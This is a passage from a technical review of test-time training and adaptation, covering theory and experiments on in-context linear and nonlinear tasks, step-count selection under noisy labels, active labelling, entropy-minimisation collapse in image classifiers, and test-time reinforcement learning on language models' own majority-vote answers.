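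On average u equals nβ, so W = I/n, where I is the identity matrix, would be right on average. But u varies a lot between prompts when n is small compared with d. Pretraining on random tasks therefore leads to a more cautious matrix, I/(n + d + 1), with an expected squared error of

‖β‖² × (d + 1)/(n + d + 1)

Test-time training uses k more labelled examples from the same task. The model predicts each of their labels from the same n context examples, and one gradient step on the summed squared errors gives

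W ← W + 2η(Σⱼ eⱼxⱼ)uᵀ

where eⱼ is the label of example j minus its prediction. For large n and d and the best learning rate, this step lowers the expected squared error by about

‖β‖² × k/(k + d) × d³/(n + d)³

The factor k/(k + d) reflects sampling error. Since β has d unknown entries, it takes about d examples to get half the largest possible gain. The last factor shrinks as the context grows, because the model has less left to learn.

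With n = k = d and ‖β‖ = 1, the update reduces the error by ½ × ⅛ = 1/16, from about 1/2 to 7/16. The best learning rate depends on ‖β‖². Unlike a proxy's alignment strength, ‖β‖² is a quantity the operator can estimate, using the average squared label.

Even with unlimited k, the error in this example would fall only to 3/8. The pretrained matrix passes on the random variation of u in all d directions, and the update, a single column times a single row, cannot remove it from all of them. Starting from W = 0 avoids this problem but gives up everything the model learned in pretraining. For n = d, both large, the errors are:

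| k/d | Start from the pretrained matrix | Start from zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.438 | 0.500 |
| 4/3 | 0.429 | 0.429 |
| 4 | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| 9 | 0.388 | 0.100 |

Pretraining therefore helps only while labels are scarce. Gozeten and colleagues found the same crossover in a model with the GPT-2 architecture that they trained on linear tasks.

A longer context can also raise the error after the update. With k = 2d, the error is 0.41 at n = 0.1d, 0.47 at n = 0.41d and 0.42 at n = d. More context improves the starting model but reduces the gain from the single step, and the second effect is larger at first as n grows.

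The k examples could instead go into the prompt. A model pretrained on prompts of 2d examples has an error of about 1/3 without any update, which is lower than 7/16. By these formulas, one update never gives a lower error than the longer prompt if pretraining covered all directions of β equally. The update is more useful when pretraining covered β's direction poorly. If the pretrained matrix does not capture that direction at all, the error stays at or above 1 however long the prompt is, while training from zero still reduces it to about d/(k + d).

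Another reason to update a model is that long prompts take a lot of compute. Gozeten and colleagues tested this with TabPFN, a transformer that classifies rows of a table after reading labelled rows as context. After test-time training, the model did almost as well with 200 labelled rows in its context as the original did with 1,000. Overall, they report that the updated model needed three to five times fewer samples. This reduction applies only to the context, because the updates themselves used 1,000 labelled rows. The compute for ordinary attention grows with the square of the context length, so making the context five times shorter reduces that part of each prediction's compute by a factor of about 25.

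In the simulations, with d = 100, n = 50 and k = 5,000, the first step brought most of the improvement, and later steps helped only if the learning rate shrank with each step.

### Nonlinear tasks

Kuwataka and Suzuki (2025), in *Test time training enhances in-context learning of nonlinear functions*, extend the theory to labels of the form f(β·x) plus noise. Both the direction β and the polynomial f change from task to task, but β always lies in the same r-dimensional part of the d-dimensional input space. After training on N labelled examples from the prompt, the model's mean absolute error exceeds the noise level by at most

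Õ(1/√width) + Õ(√(r√r/N))

with probability at least 0.99. The width is the number of units in the network's last hidden layer, and Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. Halving the second term takes four times as many labels. The theorem also needs N to be at least of order r³, or r⁴ if f is an even function. For r = 10 that is of order 1,000 or 10,000 examples, regardless of whether the inputs have a hundred dimensions or a thousand.

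This independence from d requires pretraining to find the r relevant dimensions. For that, the number of pretraining tasks and the number of examples in each must both grow at least as fast as r²d³, and faster if the polynomials have no linear term.

The algorithm starts with a proxy even though it has true labels. Its initial estimate of β is almost at a right angle to the true β, which for many polynomials makes the gradient from the true labels very weak. The pretrained attention layer's output depends on β·x in a simpler way, so the first step uses it as the target to get learning started faster. Later steps use the true labels, one new example per step, and bring the estimate as close to β as the number of examples allows.

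The theory suggests that in-context learning alone has difficulty with a changing f. But in an experiment with a two-layer GPT-2 model and d = r = 8, in-context learning performed well on new polynomials like those in pretraining, and test-time training added little. When Kuwataka and Suzuki drew the polynomials from a different distribution, test-time training clearly outperformed in-context learning, and its advantage grew with the number of examples.

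### How many steps to take with noisy labels

If the labels are noisy, taking too many steps can make the model worse, even with the right objective. Each step reuses the same few labels, so the model eventually fits their errors. Wakayama works out when to stop in *A Decision-Theoretic View of Test-Time Training* (2026).

The analysis starts from the residuals, the differences between the labels in the prompt and the model's predictions when it sees only the other examples. For small parameter changes, the model is roughly linear, and the residuals split into independent directions. Each direction has a strength λ, which measures how much the permitted parameter changes affect it. After T gradient steps on the squared residuals, the model has corrected a fraction

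1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵀ

of the residual in that direction. Correcting all of it would also fit the noise. If both the signal and the noise are normally distributed, the best fraction is λ/(λ + ω), where ω is the ratio of noise variance to signal variance. Setting the two fractions equal gives the best number of steps:

T = log(1 + λ/ω) / (−log(1 − ηλ))

For λ = 1, η = 0.1 and a signal variance of 1, the expected squared errors are:

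| Noise-to-signal ratio ω | Best T | Error with no steps | 7 steps | 23 steps | Unlimited steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 23 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1 | about 7 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 10 | about 1 | 1.00 | 2.95 | 8.31 | 10.00 |

A fixed T therefore cannot suit prompts with different amounts of noise. Taking seven steps is almost ideal in the second row, but it gives nearly three times the lowest achievable error in the first and is much worse than no update in the third.

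A single T is a compromise even within one prompt, because the model learns strong directions faster than weak ones. At ω = 0.1, a direction with λ = 5 needs about 6 steps and one with λ = 0.1 needs about 69. Some errors lie outside the directions that the permitted parameter changes can reach, so no number of steps removes them.

Stopping early matters less when there are more labels. Suppose that every example is a noisy measurement of the same unknown quantity and that ω = 1. With one example, the best error is 0.5 and a complete fit gives an error of 1. With ten examples, these errors are 0.091 and 0.100.

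### Choosing the number of steps from the prompt

The operator rarely knows ω, but labelled examples contain information about it. Wakayama proves that, in the linear approximation, T steps give exactly the Bayesian estimate for a normal prior on the correction, and that this prior widens as T increases. Each T therefore implies a variance of σ²(1 − ηλ)⁻ᵀ for the residuals in each direction, where σ² is the noise variance. The method picks the candidate T with the highest evidence, which is the probability density of the observed residuals under these variances.

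If λ = 1 in every direction, η = 0.1 and σ = 1, choosing the number of steps amounts to matching a single variance. Residuals with a mean square of 2 are half signal and half noise, and maximising the evidence gives about 7 steps. Residuals with a mean square of 11 contain much more signal, and the result is about 23 steps. These are the best values from the table. The operator must know σ or estimate it from the same residuals.

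Choosing T from the data could itself lead to overfitting, and Wakayama bounds this risk. Score each T by the negative logarithm of its evidence per example, leaving out constants, so that lower is better. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected score of the chosen T on new residuals exceeds its observed score by at most

√(v(log(number of candidates) + log(1/δ))/n)

where v is large if some candidate T badly underestimates the variance of the residuals. In the example with a mean square of 2, take n = 10, δ = 0.1 and 20 candidates, including T = 0. The bound then allows a difference of about 1.5, although the expected scores of the best T and of no update differ by only 0.15. It would take about 900 examples to bring the allowance below that difference. The guarantee also concerns the residuals in the prompt, so the chosen T need not give the lowest error on the user's question.

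The benefit in practice was small. In Wakayama's experiment, the small language model distilgpt2 was given ten pairs of digits in which the second was the first plus a hidden shift, modulo 10. In some tasks, random digits replaced 55% of the labels on average. Over 2,000 tasks, the mean squared error was 0.0747 without updates, 0.0734 with the best fixed number of steps, 8, and 0.0719 with the number chosen by evidence. The number chosen by evidence tended to be lower for noisy prompts. In a second experiment, updating the parts of the network that best fitted the prompt often failed to improve the answer to the question. Choosing parts that also affected that answer worked better than choosing at random.

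This analysis relies on the linear approximation, whose error can grow with the square of ηT. It also relies on residuals from true labels, so it does not carry over directly to entropy or pseudo-label objectives.

### Buying a few labels

An operator with an unlabelled stream can sometimes pay a person to label a few inputs. Gui, Li and Ji (2024), in *Active Test-Time Adaptation*, analyse how much this helps a classifier with two classes. Suppose that a share a of the N labelled examples comes from the original training data and the rest from the new stream, and that training gives the original data a total weight of w. With high probability, the classifier's error on the new data exceeds the lowest achievable error by at most

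w × (shift term) + √(w²/a + (1 − w)²/(1 − a)) × (sampling term)

The sampling term shrinks roughly as 1/√N. The shift term combines the estimated distance between the old and new inputs, an allowance for errors in that estimate, and twice the lowest total error that a single classifier can reach on both datasets. That error depends on the labels of the new inputs, so it cannot be determined from unlabelled data.

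If w = a, the square root equals 1 and the bound becomes a × (shift term) + (sampling term). Without new labels, a is 1. If 300 of 10,000 examples are new, a is 0.97, so the new labels reduce the shift term's contribution by 3%. Gui and colleagues conclude that for any number of new labels, some weighting makes the bound smaller than it would be without them. They compare against a classifier trained only on the original data, so their result does not show that using labels works better than label-free adaptation. A smaller upper bound also doesn't guarantee a smaller error.

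The bound is also very loose. It depends on the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of classifiers is. One example has a VC dimension of 100, which is tiny for a neural network, with 10,000 labelled examples, 10,000 unlabelled inputs from each distribution and δ = 0.05. Even if the data have not shifted and a perfect classifier exists, the bound on the error rate is 2.23 without new labels. With 300 new labels, it is 2.17 if they get 3% of the weight and 2.05 if they get the best weight, about 19%. All three values are uninformative because an error rate can never exceed 1. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that N has to be at least comparable to the VC dimension, and assume that fine-tuning a pretrained network behaves like learning with a small VC dimension.

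Their experiments make a much stronger case for labels. Their method, SimATTA, groups the inputs with high prediction entropy into clusters and requests labels for representative ones. To keep the model from forgetting its original task, it also trains on low-entropy inputs with the original model's predictions as labels. They adapted a classifier trained on photographs to art paintings, cartoons and sketches in turn, using the PACS dataset. The table gives the accuracy during adaptation to each style, and on photographs at the end:

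| Method | Art | Cartoons | Sketches | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 59.4% | 28.0% | 42.9% | 99.7% |
| Re-estimated normalisation statistics | 68.1% | 64.9% | 54.6% | 98.7% |
| *Tent*, one step per batch | 67.3% | 64.6% | 44.7% | 97.6% |
| *Tent*, ten steps per batch | 67.4% | 57.9% | 20.2% | 62.6% |
| SimATTA, fewer than 300 labels | 76.9% | 70.9% | 75.4% | 98.8% |

On sketches, using a few hundred labels raised accuracy more than 20 percentage points above the best label-free result, while extra steps of entropy minimization more than halved *Tent*'s accuracy.

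The choice of inputs to label matters too. When Gui and colleagues fine-tuned the original model on the 300 inputs with the highest entropy, its loss on the new data was 0.77, compared with 1.88 for the 300 with the lowest. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) also chooses when to request labels. It labels one input per batch in at most a fixed share of batches, so a share of 5% over 1,000 batches would give at most 50 labels. It selects batches where adaptation looks reliable and, within each, an input where the model still responds to correction.

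## Simulations and image benchmarks: do the predicted step counts and failures appear?

Zhou and colleagues tested their theory in a simulation, where they could set the alignment strength, and on image benchmarks, where they had to measure it. They counted the steps to recovery only in the simulation.

### Simulated recovery times

The simulated model has one parameter and the task loss ½(θ − θ₀)². The best parameter θ₀ jumps from 0 to 3, and the model then follows the proxy gradient

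α(θ − θ₀) + b + noise

The bias b is a small constant corresponding to ζ = 0.001, and the noise follows a normal distribution with variance σ²/B. With σ = 3 and a target of ε = 1, 100 runs per setting gave these recovery times τ:

| α | B | Lower bound | Measured τ | Upper-bound formula | τ × Bα² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 16 | 59.0 | 322 | 311.9 | 12.9 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 15.6 | 77 | 78.0 | 12.3 |
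| 0.2 | 16 | 4.1 | 19 | 19.5 | 12.2 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 0.7 | 4 | 3.1 | 16.0 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 65.2 | 323.5 | 311.9 | 12.9 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 16.3 | 82 | 78.0 | 13.1 |
| 0.2 | 64 | 1.0 | 6 | 4.9 | 15.4 |

Halving α roughly quadruples the recovery time, as the theory predicts. At α = 0.2, the number of steps multiplied by the batch size stays between 304 and 384 as the batch size grows from 1 to 64. The product in the last column is noticeably higher only where recovery takes 4 or 6 steps, probably because the number of steps must be a whole number.

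The upper-bound figures match σ² log((s + ε)/ε)/(Bα²ε), where s = 3 is the size of the shift and every other constant is 1. Five of the seven measured times exceed these figures, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, because its real constants are much larger. With those constants, the guarantee for α = 0.1 and B = 16 is about 2,900 steps, or 38 times the measured 77. The close match between the measured 77 and the upper-bound figure of 78 is therefore no evidence about the constants. The simulation also gives little support to the lower bound, which concerns every algorithm on its hardest problem, because it ran only one algorithm on one problem.

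Zhou and colleagues describe the measured times as averages, but all of them are whole or half numbers, as medians of 100 runs always are and means almost never are. If they are medians, they show how long a typical run takes, whereas recovery is defined as success with probability 1 − δ at every later step. With δ = 0.1, the value used in the lower-bound column, even the best fixed learning rate needs about 97 steps to meet this stricter standard at α = 0.1 and B = 16 without bias.

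### The learning rate behind the 1/α² law

The pattern in the table also depends on the learning rate, which Zhou and colleagues do not state for the simulation. In their proof it is proportional to Bα. With η = cBα for some constant c, each step shrinks the distance to the proxy optimum by the fraction

ηα = cBα²

and the lasting fluctuations of θ have a variance of about

ησ²/(2αB) = cσ²/2

The second quantity does not depend on α or B, so changing either one changes only how fast the process runs. The recovery time must therefore vary as 1/(Bα²).

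If the learning rate were the same for all values of α, the time needed to cover the distance would grow as 1/α, and weaker alignment would leave larger fluctuations at the end. With η = 0.2, α = 0.05 and B = 16, for example, the excess risk would stay above the target on about 18% of steps indefinitely, so the model would never recover at δ = 0.1. The 1/α² law thus applies when the operator adjusts the learning rate to the alignment strength, which takes labels to measure.

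The simulation satisfies the theorem's assumptions by construction, so it can check the algebra and show how conservative the guarantee is, but not whether entropy on a real network behaves like a scaled copy of the task loss. It also kept ε, ζ and the size of the shift fixed and used independent noise, so it did not test how recovery time depends on the target or on correlation between inputs.

### Measured alignment for *Tent*

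For the benchmarks, Zhou and colleagues measured how well the gradient of *Tent*'s entropy loss agrees with the gradient of the usual classification loss, using

α̃ = ⟨∇ψ, ∇ℓ⟩ / ‖∇ℓ‖²

They averaged this over 15 kinds of image corruption:

| Dataset | Measured alignment α̃ | Change in accuracy | Corruptions with a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | +0.066 | +22.96 points | 15 of 15 |
| CIFAR-100-C | +0.705 | +14.13 points | 15 of 15 |
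| ImageNet-C | +0.171 | +14.66 points | 15 of 15 |

The alignment is positive on all three datasets, and *Tent* helps on every corruption. Across the datasets, however, the gain shrinks as alignment gets stronger, from CIFAR-10-C with the weakest alignment to CIFAR-100-C with the strongest. Zhou and colleagues state the opposite, that stronger alignment goes with larger gains.

This contradicts the paper's summary but not its theorem. The measured α̃ equals the cosine of the angle between the two gradients multiplied by the ratio of their lengths, ‖∇ψ‖/‖∇ℓ‖. A value of 0.066 therefore means an angle of 86 degrees, nearly a right angle, if the gradients are equally long, but 49 degrees if the entropy gradient is a tenth as long as the task gradient. Only the sign of α̃ does not depend on the gradients' lengths. The gain in accuracy also depends on how much accuracy the corruption had destroyed,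 and it does not measure how many steps the model needed.

The measurements do not establish the alignment condition either, because it has to hold at every parameter setting near the original model. The average can be positive even if the condition fails at some of them.

### Streams with many images of the same class in a row

A second experiment used streams from a single dataset, ImageNet-C, which makes the values of α̃ easier to compare. A parameter β controlled the order of the images. A smaller β makes images of the same class arrive together more often.

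| β | Measured alignment α̃ | Change in accuracy | Corruptions with a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | +0.171 | +14.66 points | 15 of 15 |
| 0.1 | +0.157 | +13.65 points | 15 of 15 |
| 0.01 | +0.090 | +3.61 points | 12 of 15 |
| 0.001 | −0.028 | −12.65 points | 0 of 15 |

Here alignment and accuracy gain fall together, and both are negative in the most correlated stream. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the sign of the alignment cleanly separates success from collapse, but the evidence for this is weak because only one of the four conditions had negative alignment. At β = 0.01, the average alignment was positive, yet *Tent* did not help on three corruptions.

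The result also differs from the theorems' predictions for correlated data. In the bounds, dependence between inputs only makes gradients noisier, which more steps can offset. But correlation reversed the gradient's direction in this experiment, so taking more steps does more damage. The α in the theorems can't change with the order of the images because it compares gradients averaged over the whole test distribution.

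Batch normalisation is a likely cause. In a network that uses it, the prediction for one image depends on the means and variances of the whole batch, so a batch full of dogs distorts the features of every dog in it. The theorems assume a proxy loss that depends on one input at a time. Results in *ZeroSiam* fit this explanation. The paper tested *Tent* on five networks that normalise each image separately, with ImageNet-C images either in random order or sorted by class. On ViT-Base, a vision transformer, average accuracy was 47.9% in random order and 47.3% in class order, compared with 29.9% without adaptation. The largest loss from sorting on any of the five networks was 5.5 points. Correlated streams therefore harm some architectures much more than others.

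### Proxy losses that fall without reducing the error

Yeo, Kar and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid Network Adaptation*, compared three proxies on one task. Their network estimates the distance to each point in a photograph, and the shift was a blur that imitates a camera out of focus. They adapted the network by minimising one of three quantities:

- the entropy of its predictions;
- its error in a self-supervised task based on the edges in the image;
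- its disagreement with distances computed geometrically from several photographs of the same scene, which are available only for scattered points and contain errors.

All three proxy losses fell during adaptation, but only the third reduced the true error. The runs covered several learning rates, so a single badly chosen rate cannot explain the two failures. The successful proxy is the only one that measures the quantity the network has to predict. It is more like a small set of noisy labels than a confidence score.

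Yeo and colleagues then replaced the gradient steps with a second, smaller network, which takes the feedback signal and the first network's prediction and outputs adjustments to the first network in a single pass. It was trained with labels, so it could learn how the signal relates to the true error. It was also less sensitive to a poor signal than gradient descent was. Bounds on the number of gradient steps don't apply to this method, but it still needs an informative signal.

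A model's own judgement can also be informative, if adaptation doesn't change the part of the model that judges. *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts* (Samiei, Jamalkhah and Soleymani Baghshah, 2026) studies two artificial agents that have developed a shared code. A sender describes an object, and a receiver must pick it out from a set of candidates. The message "dog" is enough if the other candidates are cars, but not if they are dogs of other breeds. At test time the receiver gives no feedback, so the sender improves its message until its own message-reading module can identify the object. Samiei and colleagues freeze that module, which helps prevent the sender from lowering the proxy loss by changing how it reads messages.

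Samiei and colleagues report that adaptation consistently made communication more accurate on harder objects and candidate sets. However, the sender's reading module is still only a proxy for the receiver's. The researchers acknowledge that the two agents may make different choices on unfamiliar inputs, even though the agents represent messages in similar ways.

### Adapting only on images that the model gets wrong

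Entropy minimisation can improve a model's accuracy even when its initial predictions on the adaptation images are all wrong. *The Entropy Enigma* tested this on ImageNet photographs with a moderate level of random noise, adapting the model to one set of images for up to 1,000 steps and measuring its accuracy on a separate set. Adapting to all the images in the first set raised accuracy by 12.38 points. The gain was still 10.50 points without the 45% of images that the original model classified correctly, and 7.88 points without any image whose true class was among the model's ten most likely answers.

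Every initial pseudo-label in these reduced sets was wrong, so the improvement can't have come from reinforcing initially correct predictions. All images share the adapted parameters, so an update that sharpens a wrong prediction on one noisy image may also make the features of other noisy images clearer.

This does not always work. *ZeroSiam* reports a similar test with the most severe corruptions, in which *Tent* adapted each network to misclassified images only, one at a time, before it was tested on the full dataset. On three of the five networks, accuracy ended up lower than without adaptation. On ViT-Base, average accuracy barely changed, from 29.9% to 30.7%, but it rose from 54.7% to 77.5% on images with altered brightness and fell from 47.2% to 0.2% on foggy images. All the pseudo-labels were wrong in both cases, so their error rate cannot explain the difference.

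A model can lower its entropy even on inputs that have no right answer. In another *ZeroSiam* experiment, an entropy-based method called CETA reached 67.3% on foggy images, but only 27.2% when it had first adapted to images of random noise.

### More steps, lower accuracy

*The Entropy Enigma* describes two phases, first rising and then falling accuracy, in runs of 50,000 *Tent* steps on a ResNet-50 image classifier with three collections of corrupted ImageNet photographs. For each phase, the paper compares the change in accuracy with how compact and well separated the clusters of image features were, and with how far their centres lay from the average features of the training classes.

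The clusters became tighter in more than 98% of cases in both phases, so an operator who watched only how well the features clustered would see steady progress even while accuracy fell. In the first phase, when accuracy was rising, tighter clusters went with larger gains (a correlation of 0.70). In the second phase, accuracy fell more when the clusters moved further from the training classes (a correlation of −0.79). That distance gives a better warning, but computing it requires the training data, which a deployed system often lacks.

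*ZeroSiam* measured the same decline over repeated passes through the test images. With ViT-Base and images in random order, the average accuracies over 15 corruptions were:

| Passes through the test images | *Tent* | *ZeroSiam* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.9% | 29.9% |
| 1 | 47.9% | 62.6% |
| 3 | 45.5% | 65.7% |
| 5 | 41.3% | 65.7% |

One pass covers 50,000 images, or about 780 steps with batches of 64. *Tent* lost 6.6 points between the first pass and the fifth but still scored well above the unadapted model.

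Some failures occurred much earlier than the averages show. After one pass, accuracy had risen from 9.4% to 42.4% on images with Gaussian noise but had fallen from 6.7% to 1.4% on images with shot noise, a similar-looking corruption, so no single number of steps would have suited both.

*Tent* did worse still on a stream that mixed all 15 corruptions. All five networks ended below their unadapted accuracy, and the average fell from 29.9% to 14.3%. This stream contained 750,000 images, 15 times as many as an ordinary pass, so the drop could be due to the extra steps, the mixture of corruptions, or both.

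The results for the new method in *ZeroSiam* suggest that the entropy objective causes the decline, rather than long adaptation itself. The method passes an image's features through an extra linear layer and minimises the entropy of the resulting prediction. A second term penalises any difference between this prediction and a fixed target, which is the prediction made without the extra layer. The loss is still zero if both predictions assign all their probability to the same single class for every image, so avoiding collapse depends on how the updates behave during adaptation. Letting gradients flow through the target as well reduced a ResNet-50's average accuracy on class-ordered streams from 51.6% to 20.5%.

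### Collapse that begins with skewed predictions

The same method can succeed on one corruption and fail on another. Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, trace collapse to a skew in the model's predictions that is present before adaptation starts. A shift can push the features of one class across a decision boundary, so that the model predicts a second class too often. Entropy minimisation makes these predictions more confident and pulls nearby images in the same direction.

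Two of the four examples concern a network trained on breast-tissue images from one hospital, which has to recognise tumours in images from other hospitals. The other two concern ImageNet classes.

| Test images | Class | True share | Predicted before adaptation | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | Normal tissue | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Hospital 5 | Normal tissue | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
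| ImageNet, moderate noise | Christmas stocking | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet, heavy fog | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

At hospital 5, 50.4% of the images contained a tumour, but the original network predicted one in only 15.0%, so it missed tumours in at least 35.4% of all images. After adaptation it missed every tumour, although its average confidence would have looked excellent.

Four examples are too few to establish how much skew a model tolerates or that skew causes every collapse. But the *ZeroSiam* experiments are consistent with the fog example. After one pass of *Tent*, the same type of network's accuracy fell from 33.6% to 3.1% on foggy images, while it rose from 69.3% to 70.4% on images with altered brightness.

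Nielen and colleagues counter the skew by weighting each image's entropy by 1/(K × predicted share of its class), where K is the number of classes. At hospital 5, an image classified as normal would initially get a weight of 0.59, and one classified as a tumour 3.33. Both predicted classes then have the same total weight in the update. They report that this prevented collapse on four medical datasets and ImageNet-C.

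An operator could check the predicted class shares before adapting, because this requires no labels. The check works only if the operator knows roughly how common each class should be. If hospital 5 had treated mostly healthy patients, 85% normal predictions might have been correct.

### Recovery times on real networks

Experiments on real networks support using the sign of the alignment as a guide to whether *Tent* helps, and they show that correlated streams and long adaptation can do harm. None of them measured a recovery time, so they don't test the 1/α² law or the constants in the bounds.

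The ImageNet-C streams would allow a first test of the predicted step counts. The measured alignment fell from 0.171 in random order to 0.090 at β = 0.01. If the gradient noise stayed the same, recovery should take (0.171/0.090)² ≈ 3.6 times as many steps. Comparing datasets would be less informative. The measured values for CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C imply that step counts differ by a factor of 114, but much of that may reflect differences in gradient length.

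Such a test would need many runs per condition, a measurement of the noise, a new learning rate for each level of alignment and a value for the competitive risk R. Choosing R is a more basic problem for *Tent*, because the model may have collapsed by the time the entropy stops falling. If R were set to the collapsed model's task loss, almost any earlier version of the network would count as recovered.

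## Language models trained on their own majority answers

Test-time reinforcement learning rewards a language model for agreeing with its own majority answer. Niu and colleagues describe it as a hybrid of two ways to improve a deployed model, using more computation on each question and updating the parameters. In TTRL, the version by Zuo and colleagues, the most common of N = 64 sampled answers becomes the label, and 32 of the answers then receive a reward of 1 if they match it and 0 if they don't. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then updates the model to make answers with a positive result more probable and the others less probable. The updated model answers other questions, and later answers the earlier ones again for a new majority vote.

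Suppose 20 of the 32 answers used for training match the label. The average reward is 0.625, so matching answers score +0.375 and the others score −0.625. If all 32 agree, every score is zero and the question no longer contributes to the update, whether the shared answer is right or wrong.

AIME 2024 is a set of 30 questions from an American mathematics competition. Zuo and colleagues went through it 80 times, sampling 153,600 answers to the same 30 questions.

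### Gains on test questions

The table gives the accuracy of three models before and after training. AMC and MATH-500 also contain competition mathematics problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |
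| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |

Each model trained on the questions it was later tested on, but without their true answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved on benchmarks it had not trained on.

More surprisingly, models became more accurate than the majority votes they were trained on. On AMC, the average accuracy of a trained 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was more than 20 points higher than the accuracy of the original model's majority vote over 16 answers. On MATH-500, TTRL performed almost as well as training on the true answers to the same questions.

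Zuo and colleagues explain this partly by a "lucky hit". On AIME 2024, only 37% of the initial majority labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were, because a wrong answer that differs from a wrong label still gets the correct reward of 0. This explanation is weaker than the 92% suggests. The model initially solved 12.9% of the questions, so a rule that never rewarded any answer would have been right about 87% of the time and taught the model nothing. Also, when a question's label is wrong, every answer that earns a reward is wrong.

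Some of the gain may also have come from the model learning to finish its answers properly, which has little to do with mathematics. Zuo and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500. Accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% on the easiest level and from 22.3% to 39.2% on the hardest. Before training, however, the model scored 36.3% on the middle level, higher than on the easiest, so difficulty cannot explain all its errors. On the easiest level, its answers also shrank from about 2,300 tokens (word fragments) to about 620 after training.

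*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable reinforcement learning results for Qwen2.5 models on MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024 to data contamination, which means that test material was already in the training data. A majority vote could then return memorised answers. The Llama model also improved, though by less on the mathematics benchmarks.

### Wrong majorities and unlucky samples

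*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* separates two reasons why a majority label can be wrong. The analysis assumes that each question has only two possible answers. Let p be the probability that one sampled answer is right. The population majority, which is the majority answer with unlimited samples, is right if p > ½ and wrong if p < ½. A finite sample can produce the other majority by chance, with probability V. The label is therefore wrong with probability V if p > ½ and 1 − V if p < ½.

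Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, gives

V ≤ exp(−2N(p − ½)²)

At p = 0.6, this bound reaches 5% at about 150 answers. An exact calculation requires only 67, so the 64 answers in TTRL come close. At p = 0.52, the bound needs about 3,750 answers. The exact probabilities of a wrong label are:

| Answers sampled | p = 0.6 | p = 0.52 | p = 0.4 |
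|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 48.0% | 60.0% |
| 15 | 21.3% | 43.7% | 78.7% |
| 65 | 5.1% | 37.3% | 94.9% |
| 151 | 0.6% | 31.1% | 99.4% |

At p = 0.4, sampling more answers makes the wrong label more likely to win the vote. We cannot tell from the votes alone which column a question belongs to, because a 60–40 split looks the same whichever answer is right. The column is therefore another property that unlabelled data do not identify.

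Most mathematics questions have many possible wrong answers, so the right answer only needs to be more common than each wrong one. Given enough samples, a model that is right 20% of the time still produces the right label if no single wrong answer reaches 20%. The two-answer analysis is therefore too pessimistic when the model's errors are spread over many different answers.

### From wrong labels to a worse model

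The same analysis bounds the loss of a model trained on these labels. It uses Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. Here the preferred answer is the one that matches the vote. Suppose that p is at least γ away from ½ on every question, and scale the loss to lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss measured against the true preferences is at most

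(loss on the voted labels) + (share of questions with a wrong population majority) + exp(−2Nγ²) + (sampling term)

The sampling term shrinks as the number of training pairs grows, and the exponential term shrinks as N, the number of answers per question, grows. The share of wrong majorities doesn't depend on either number. If that share is 20% and γ = 0.1, the share and the exponential term add up to 0.48 with 64 answers per question and 0.20 with 300.

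The bound assumes two possible answers, independent training pairs, and a fixed model that generates all the answers. It therefore covers one update at a time, because each update changes the model's answers and may change how often the majority answer is wrong.

A method without outside information cannot in general correct a wrong population majority, so *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* proposes PC-Dr.DPO, which limits the damage from sampling error. PC-Dr.DPO updates more cautiously on questions with a weak majority. It also stores a model's answers to a question once they all agree, and trains on them again if a later vote disagrees. For one Llama model on MATH-500, storing answers raised the final accuracy from 56.3% to 58.4%. Storing answers protects against forgetting, but the stored answers may be wrong.

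PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the best of three other methods in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark, with 18 wins, four ties and two cases in which every method collapsed. Some wins were tiny, such as 53.0% against 52.7% on AMC. The largest win was on mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. A small Qwen model that originally scored 39.5% reached 45.3% with PC-Dr.DPO, while the other methods reduced it to 10.9% or less.

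### How a false majority grows

The effect of repeated updates is easy to calculate for one question with two possible answers. If the vote is large enough to reflect p exactly, the proxy loss is

ψ = 1 − max(p, 1 − p)

which is lowest when the model always gives the same answer. Let a single parameter z determine p through p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and use a learning rate of 1. Two models that start on opposite sides of ½ then develop as follows:

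| Steps | p, starting at 0.6 | p, starting at 0.4 | Proxy loss of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

When the majority answer is wrong, each update makes it more common and the next vote more decisive, while correct answers receive no reward. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) call this false-popular mode collapse in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. They found that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with a benchmark's difficulty. In Zuo and colleagues' experiment on AIME 2024, that share was initially 63%.

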